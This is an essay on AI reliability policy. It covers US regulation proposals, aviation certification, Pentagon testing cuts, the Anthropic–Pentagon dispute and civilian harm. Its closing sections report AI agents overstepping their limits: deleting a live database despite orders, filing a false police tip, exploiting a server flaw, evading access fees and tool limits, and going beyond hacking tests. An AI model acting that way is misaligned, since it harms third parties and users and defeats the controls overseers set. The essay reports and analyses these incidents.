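The federal government relied mainly on voluntary promises in 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the six companies that signed it agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Because the accord remains nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can still launch a model.

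Three proposals in Congress would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how much developers must prove.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would directly restrain developers by requiring them to get outside approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would check the models.

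Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Critics of the July version, including the advocacy group ARI, said it let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. It would also have overridden state laws immediately, while the private checking system meant to replace them took years to build. The revised version partly answers this criticism by letting the government block models and leaving stronger state laws in place. A June draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had instead included a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

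The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, could use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and officials could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. No other proposal would regulate the research behind the products so directly. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

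The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision directly concerns reliability, because an agent that does something its user never intended is unreliable by definition. It also covers the cases where buyers' demands are weakest, because the victims are outsiders. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin only after 18 months, during which Anthropic would release four to six new models at the pace Dario Amodei described in 2025. The government could still issue emergency orders almost immediately.

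| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponement to 2027 and 2028 | Dependable performance |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Disclosure, and prevention of catastrophe for the most powerful models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure about catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure about catastrophic risks |
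| White House commitments | Voluntary | Audits and internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Outside checks, with a government power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Prevention of catastrophe, limits on pace, liability for unintended actions |

A rule about catastrophes can incidentally improve ordinary reliability. If an evaluator stops a model because it ignores instructions in a test for catastrophic risk, customers also avoid a model that ignores instructions. But a model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still make up a company's refund policy, and no American rule in the table would stop its developer from selling it.

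### Civil aviation as a contrast

Regulators do require proof of reliability for airliners. A manufacturer cannot deliver a new type to an airline until a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has certified the design. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must generally be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Test flights cannot demonstrate a failure rate this low. By the calculation used earlier for testing AI agents, doing so with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead analyse the design, calculate how its parts could fail together and trace each piece of critical software back to a written requirement. This is much harder for a large neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and developers never write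 down most of that behaviour as requirements.

Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a study for the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI recklessly and found little sign of it. The industry was moving slowly, and Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, highlights its measured approach of applying AI first where safety did not depend on it. A later opinion article in Aviation Week, *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, describes the same pattern. AI was helping to predict when aircraft need maintenance but was still far from guiding them.

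This is strong evidence that a demand for reliability can restrain companies that compete fiercely. Boeing and Airbus have strong reasons to beat each other to market, but neither can sell a plane with a flight computer that regulators will not certify. Airlines also have reasons to refuse such a plane, since a crash kills passengers and crew and frightens away customers. Few business buyers of AI have so much to lose, and none can count on a regulator to hold back every supplier at once.

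The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the system can fail. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Engineers added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS was ordinary software rather than AI, so engineers could in principle have analysed it fully before the aircraft entered service.

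In a 2020 report, the US House of Representatives' transport committee blamed both competitive pressure and weak oversight. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing had withheld important information about MCAS from the agency, airlines and pilots. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

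The airlines also gave Boeing a commercial reason to play down MCAS. They wanted a plane that their existing pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. The airlines' demand worked against their own safety because they did not know what Boeing was leaving out.

Hunt's lesson still holds after the MAX case, but more narrowly. Certification restrains a manufacturer when the examiner is independent of it and understands the system. The need for independence favours the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators over auditors whom the companies choose and pay, as under the White House commitments. Government evaluators still might not do better, since the FAA delegated its work partly because it had too few experts, and AI companies can outbid governments for specialists.

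After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion in direct costs, far more than it could have saved by hurrying. The closest equivalent for AI is the US order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but officials issued it over national security rather than reliability.

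The pace of AI development would make aviation's method hard to copy. Hunt notes that AI systems change much faster than aircraft and are more opaque. The FAA certified the MAX more than five years after Boeing launched the programme, and the certificate applied to a fixed design. A frontier model that waited that long would be obsolete before its release, and each update could require a new certificate. Regulators could more realistically require proof of reliability for particular uses, such as adjusting a patient's treatment. That would protect patients, but the developer could still release the same model for other uses without waiting.

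## Whether militaries have held back unreliable systems

Armed forces, like aviation regulators, have examiners who check a product before anyone depends on it. They need these examiners because the people who buy weapons don't automatically act on soldiers' need for ones that work. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran too deep and often exploded early or not at all. The navy had done little live testing before the war, partly to save money. Crews soon reported the failures, but the bureau in charge of torpedoes tended to blame the crews, and the navy took until the autumn of 1943 to fix the main faults. The crews suffered from these faults but had little power to refuse the torpedo.

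### How the Pentagon examines weapons

Operational tests are supposed to find such faults before troops depend on a weapon. Ordinary service members, rather than the manufacturer's engineers, use it in conditions that resemble combat. The army, navy and air force run these tests, and since the 1980s a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has overseen them. This outside check is useful because a service that has spent ten years on a weapon usually wants it to pass. DOT&E approves test plans and reports results to the defence secretary and Congress, but it cannot ban a weapon itself. Military lawyers also review whether troops could use each new weapon lawfully.

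Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, also requires senior officials to review any autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless it meets specific exemptions, according to a Department of Defense summary. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised the directive's aims as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow people to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

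The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Horowitz told Schneider that separate policies and treaties, not the directive, keep people involved in decisions to use force by making commanders responsible for each attack. The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. If the Pentagon weakened it, commanders would still be responsible, but they might be using weapons that fewer people had examined.

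It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever stopped an unreliable weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Breaking Defense suggests this could be because no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or because officials had exempted the ones that were. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". By August 2023 the Pentagon had begun using the process, but an official said the details were classified. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to notify lawmakers of waivers.

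A review can restrain companies even if it never rejects a weapon, because they might not propose one they expect officials to refuse. But a weapon nobody proposed leaves no public record, so no one can say how often this has happened.

The weapons militaries have fielded offer better evidence. Horowitz says the United States and about 40 other militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can shoot at incoming missiles by itself when there are too many for its operator to handle. Most of these systems follow fixed rules against a narrow kind of target, so engineers can predict their behavior fairly well.

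Militaries have been more careful with newer systems. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that chooses its own targets, though the Pentagon has never directly denied this. The Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but in 2023 its maker's chief executive said that an operator had to approve each strike. This requirement limits how the drone is used, and Just Security attributes such policies partly to remaining technical problems, including hacking and attacks on the wrong target. Other armies may accept more risk. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a drone in February 2025 that can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without any contact with an operator.

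### Cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, to stop work that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote that redundant work was affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems to the warfighter". He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

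Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the testing office had 94 people before Hegseth's order, 82 of them civilians. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) describes a larger cut, from 126 civilian posts to 30, because it counts authorized posts. The letter puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. According to its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 173 weapon programmes in 2025. That is nearly six for each of the 30 remaining civilian posts, compared with 1.4 for each of the original 126. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support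 contract.

The cuts reduced the office's influence as well as its capacity. It lost senior civilians who, according to GAO's findings in the Warren letter, had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. Staff also worried that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that staff warned troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This would undermine the military argument, because soldiers cannot refuse a weapon over a fault nobody has told them about, even if they care as much as ever about reliability. The warnings came partly from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs, and they are not evidence that troops have already received a faulty weapon.

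The cuts may not save much time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing them repeatedly during development, and that the Pentagon could buy weapons faster if it did the same.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set out its plans for AI in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the third such strategy in four years, so the hurry predates Hegseth. But he was unusually blunt about the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but presumably meant how closely a system does what people intend, which would include its reliability.

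The memorandum orders several changes:

- The Pentagon must be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and must make this a main criterion when it chooses suppliers.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules.
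- Officials must measure how fast the leading projects deploy AI and report the results every month.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems will face a budget review.
- Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

Seven projects lead the effort, each with a deadline of six months for a first demonstration.

| Project | Purpose | Kind of system |
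|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways for combat units to fight with AI and against it | Weapons and tactics |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes | Planning tools linked to weapons |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war against enemies that use AI | Planning and development |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | Weapons development |
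| Project Grant | Make deterrence more active and its results easier to interpret | Planning |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million staff | General office tool |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop AI agents for administrative work | General office tool |

The strategy therefore covers much more than weapons, and much of it concerns products like those businesses buy. The risk that Hegseth told officials to accept could mean a badly worded email in one project and a strike on the wrong building in another, but the memorandum doesn't set separate standards for the two kinds of project.

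The 30-day target leaves little time to find rare faults. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take the 30,000 faultless runs calculated earlier, or 1,000 a day. That might be possible in simulation, but not in an exercise with troops. Testers would also have to start again with the next model.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* says the strategy measures success by the speed of adoption and "not by reliability or performance". This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how much AI systems help with missions, though he did not ask them to record how often the systems fail.

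The memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09, though it tells officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with its orders. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* takes this to imply that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the limit on the new board's power wouldn't obviously protect it.

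### How belief in a race weakens testing

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that countries were not spending enough on military AI for it to count as an arms race in the usual sense. But he warned that leaders who believe they are in a race may shorten their tests to field a system before a rival does. If the rival does the same out of the same fear, both end up with less dependable systems. Soldiers still suffer when those systems fail, but their leaders weigh that harm against the possibility of losing a war.

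Leaders who choose speed may sometimes be right, since an army that waits for a perfect drone while its enemy uses adequate ones will lose soldiers because of the delay. Scharre argues that leaders' fear of falling behind can be mistaken, and that acting on it can help create the race they feared.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) make a related criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Safety engineers normally begin with a risk threshold, the highest rate of dangerous failures they will accept, and then demand evidence that a system stays below it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to justify looser thresholds and to replace established engineering methods with vaguer ones.

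A looser threshold also requires less testing. If engineers accept one dangerous failure in 100 missions instead of one in 10,000, they need only about a hundredth as many faultless runs. They could then complete every required test and still approve a system that fails dangerously nearly 100 times as often as the old threshold allowed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. By February 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted to keep both out, but the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed any lawful use.

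Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, but his objection to fully autonomous weapons was largely about reliability. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

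Amodei said the Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to name Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Hegseth did declare the company a supply-chain risk. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this as essentially barring Anthropic from federal contracts, though many agencies kept using Claude.

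The courts have disagreed about the decision. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

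In the commercial argument, buyers demand reliability and developers respond. But in this case the developer said its product was not reliable enough, and the buyer punished it for insisting on a limit.

Horowitz considers the whole dispute needless because Anthropic was worried about a request that might never come. As far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking the company for weapons run by large language models, and the Pentagon's own review would probably have stopped such a weapon. An autonomous weapon also generally has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in distant data centres cannot control it.

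On this reading, the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits and did not particularly want unreliable weapons. A contract that permits any lawful use doesn't require anyone to build a weapon that fails its tests. Schneider also suspects that surveillance was the harder issue. But Horowitz's confidence depends on the Pentagon's internal checks, and a supplier's refusal is most useful when those checks are weak. The punishment may also discourage other developers from telling the Pentagon that a model is not ready.

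### The June memorandum

Donald Trump's next order on military AI, signed on 5 June, called for both reliability and speed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and to test it rigorously. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Klare considers this more cautious than the administration's earlier approach. But the memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay".

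It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a different kind of dependability, since a tool is of little use in a war if its supplier can switch it off. However, the requirement could make faults harder to fix, because a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a model it had already supplied might need permission to change or withdraw it.

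The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Gallego warned that a hasty revision could lead to accidental attacks on American or allied troops. He added that an enemy might trigger such accidents in poorly tested weapons to get allies to stop letting American forces use their bases. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the review has become weaker.

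Strict rules also do little if officials don't follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO report in which officials said the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines.

### Front-line weapons and planning tools

The incentive Horowitz describes should be strongest for weapons at the front, where operators quickly see what fails. Ukraine's security service saw its Altius drones miss and stopped using them. Cheap drones weaken this incentive, though, because nobody is on board and a miss costs little. If a $1 million missile hits its target 90% of the time and a $10,000 drone does so 20% of the time, each hit costs about $1.1 million with the missile and $50,000 with the drone. An army might therefore sensibly choose the less reliable weapon.

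The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, to build large numbers of affordable drones quickly and win "the cost exchange", according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Troops can tolerate many drones that miss, but not drones that attack their own side, so there is still a strong case for testing carefully for dangerous failures.

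Planning tools give their users much less feedback. Horowitz's example is the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines public and classified information about enemy forces for senior commanders. It may give them increasingly specific recommendations, and a commander who follows a bad one may never learn that another plan would have worked better. Horowitz worries that users will trust such tools too much, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias".

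*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains why overconfidence is most likely with new technology. New technology often goes through a "hype period", when people believe it works better than it does and stop looking for errors. Later, people may distrust a system that has become dependable. Overconfidence does little harm when a calculator splits a restaurant bill, but it could be disastrous in a system that warns of nuclear attack. Developers would have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to learn from.

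In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. The system did not use AI, but an officer who had learned to trust a more impressive system might not have questioned its warning.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, and Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that combine information and propose plans. The review Horowitz trusts to stop unreliable weapons may therefore not cover the tools he worries about most. Anthropic's objection did not cover those tools either, since the Pentagon was already using Claude for planning.

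A business AI agent usually resembles the planning tool more than the weapon, and sometimes the same model does both jobs. A manager who lets an agent rank job applicants never learns how the rejected ones would have done, just as a court never learns that its bail software was wrong about someone in jail. A coding agent is more like a front-line weapon, because programmers notice many of its failures almost immediately. But even a careful software company rarely has examiners who are independent of the team that wants to use the product, as the Pentagon does in its testing office, DOT&E.

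## Who bears the harm when weapons or commercial AI fail

A missile that misses its target and lands in an empty field mainly hurts the army that fired it, which has wasted the missile and still has to deal with the target. If it lands on a house, the family inside suffers far more than the army does. Soldiers' demand for reliable weapons gives civilians some protection, because accurate missiles hit fewer houses by accident.

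Demand for reliability doesn't help civilians when a weapon works but the decision to fire it was wrong. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that the US government blames the bombing on out-of-date maps. More accurate bombs would only have made the aircraft more certain to hit the embassy.

### Why civilians can rarely claim compensation

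The law of war can punish people who harm civilians on purpose, but it does little about accidents. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon that sinks a cruise ship after mistaking it for a warship. However many people drown, the sinking is a war crime only if someone acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. States must make reparation for serious violations of the law of war, but they often refuse to accept responsibility.

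The gap extends beyond autonomous weapons. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that no one is liable for a lawful attack that unintentionally harms civilians, however many it kills. Crootof (2023) adds in *Implementing War Torts* that individual victims of unlawful attacks rarely have a right to compensation either. States sometimes create special bodies to settle claims, such as the proposed commission for Ukraine, but each helps only the victims of one crisis.

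A civilian's claim can be narrow under American law. The Foreign Claims Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lets the armed forces pay people abroad for deaths, injuries and damaged property. It excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from an act of US forces in combat, with a small exception for some aircraft accidents on the way to or from a mission. A shopkeeper can therefore claim if an army lorry crushes the shop during a routine delivery, but generally not if a misdirected shell destroys it in a battle.

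Commanders may still offer voluntary payments, which the Pentagon calls ex gratia payments. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen, including 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa. (The report's table and text give different figures for one strike. If the text is right, the total is 132 deaths.) The department decided that payments were not appropriate for any of the strikes. It says that the law does not require such payments and that they are not meant to compensate families for their loss.

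Victims do better when a government takes up their case. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system, which could operate automatically but was then under partial human control, had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. The crew authorised the shot even though other data suggested the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, less than $250,000 for each victim, without admitting fault.

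Crootof notes that the United States offered compensation soon after the disaster, and suggests that states may object less to paying than to accepting moral blame. Crootof therefore proposes treating such accidents as torts, which are wrongs that oblige someone to pay without making them a criminal. Tort law changed greatly during the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure strangers by accident. A similar law between states would make a country pay whenever its autonomous weapons seriously violated the law of war, even if it had taken every precaution.

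Strict liability makes a state pay for the harm its weapons cause even if nobody was careless. Under the more common rule of negligence, victims would have to prove carelessness, which is nearly impossible when no engineer can fully explain what the weapon did. Strict liability also gives a state a reason to use a dangerous weapon less often, since under negligence a careful state owes nothing no matter how often it uses the weapon.

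If states were strictly liable only for autonomous weapons, a commander might choose an ordinary bomb that was more likely to kill civilians but would cost the treasury nothing in compensation. Crootof's 2022 version of the proposal avoids this by making states pay for civilian harm from any act of war. But taxpayers would still pay, not the commander or the contractor, and the sums might be too small to change anyone's plans. Britain has awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Thompson and colleagues, an average of less than £5,000 per case. The states with the most autonomous weapons would also have to agree to the scheme, even though they would probably pay the most.

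### Why armies still try to spare civilians

Even without a duty to pay compensation, armies have reasons to avoid harming civilians. The law forbids them to target civilians or to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and officers who deliberately break these rules can go to prison. The Department of War also writes that fewer civilian casualties help to keep the support of partner governments and local people and make operations more legitimate. An army that kills villagers may lose informants and gain enemies, so it eventually bears some of the harm itself.

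How much this matters depends on who is in charge. In 2022, after deadly strikes in Syria and Afghanistan drew national attention, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and respond to it better. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Senior officers had advised Pete Hegseth to keep the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

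Those officers apparently believed that protecting civilians served the army's interests, but they could not make the decision. The leadership later faced political consequences for the cuts. American strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, including 120 children, and sources told CNN that a shortage of civilian-protection staff had probably contributed. More than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon publish its investigation, and members of Congress proposed limiting Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon answered their questions. Defense One reported in August that the criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

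Some people speculated that the United States had relied on AI or on old intelligence in the Minab attack, but Thompson and colleagues cite no finding that it did. More than five months later, the Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation, so the public could not tell whether a weapon, a database or a person had failed. That made it hard to demand the right fix.

### Commercial failures that hurt buyers and users

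People harmed by commercial AI can generally sue the company responsible, which has no combat exception to rely on. So they already have, at least in principle, the remedy Crootof wants to create for civilians. Whether they need it depends partly on their relationship with the company.

Buyers are best placed to put pressure on a developer. In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Lemkin described the episode publicly, Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Lemkin knew what had happened and which company to blame, and he could easily have switched to another company.

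Chatbot users are in a weaker position, particularly when they are young or ill. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies it caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT.

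In these cases, the same customer may be both satisfied and harmed. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day looks like a person who values the product in the company's figures. The eventual complaint may come from a parent who never used the product and learned about the conversations only after their child died.

These cases have produced some restraint. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, faced several suits, including one from the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who died in 2024. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company cited concerns from regulators, parents and safety experts, so lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Withdrawing a popular product from these users was a bigger concession than any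 business buyer is known to have obtained from a developer. But Character.AI is not a frontier developer, and it restricted the product years after launching it.

### Commercial failures that hurt outsiders

Third parties may suffer when an AI system is wrong about them. In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had learned from Google that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. No such lawsuit existed, but Google's AI had put the claim at the top of its search results, and Wolf River tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Wolf River sued in March 2025. PPC Land counted at least six such defamation suits over AI in the United States in the previous two years.

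The people who searched for Wolf River were Google's users, and they had little reason to complain because they believed what they read. They hired another contractor. Wolf River found out only because some of them explained why they had left. A firm whose customers never mentioned the search result might have concluded that business was slow.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac alleges in a lawsuit that he lost a concert after Google's AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender (OECD, *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, 2026). Two publishers in Munich also sued Google after its summaries wrongly linked them to fraud. Before suing, they sent Google a formal demand to stop, but it did not correct the claims, ASIS International (2026) reported. The Munich court held Google directly responsible, in what appears to be the first ruling of its kind, according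 to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims about a business*. Google said that the errors were narrow and that it would appeal.

In all these cases, a more reliable system would have harmed nobody. The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is different. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

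Grok was reliably doing what its users asked when it edited images to put real people in revealing clothing. X first limited image requests to paying subscribers, who could still make these edits. It blocked them only in mid-January, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and British and Californian officials had opened investigations. Governments forced X to restrict the product on behalf of people its customers were harming.

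A user can also harm someone in person. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. If the claim is correct, a product her son found agreeable contributed to her death, and she had no opportunity to complain about it.

### Harm done during testing

A developer can harm outsiders before it has sold anything. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing the model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form as though it might know something about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

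The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that officials criticised the company for a two-month delay. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person or given a family false hope, and neither that person nor the family would have had reason to suspect that an AI company was responsible.

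Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, describes several other kinds of unwanted action by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that one model had searched a state agency's database without paying.

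Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. As Rijo points out, the company investigated itself, and it didn't disclose how many incidents it found or what share of test runs they occurred in. It also didn't name most of the affected organisations, partly at their request.

Anthropic had already reported more serious cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond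 the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

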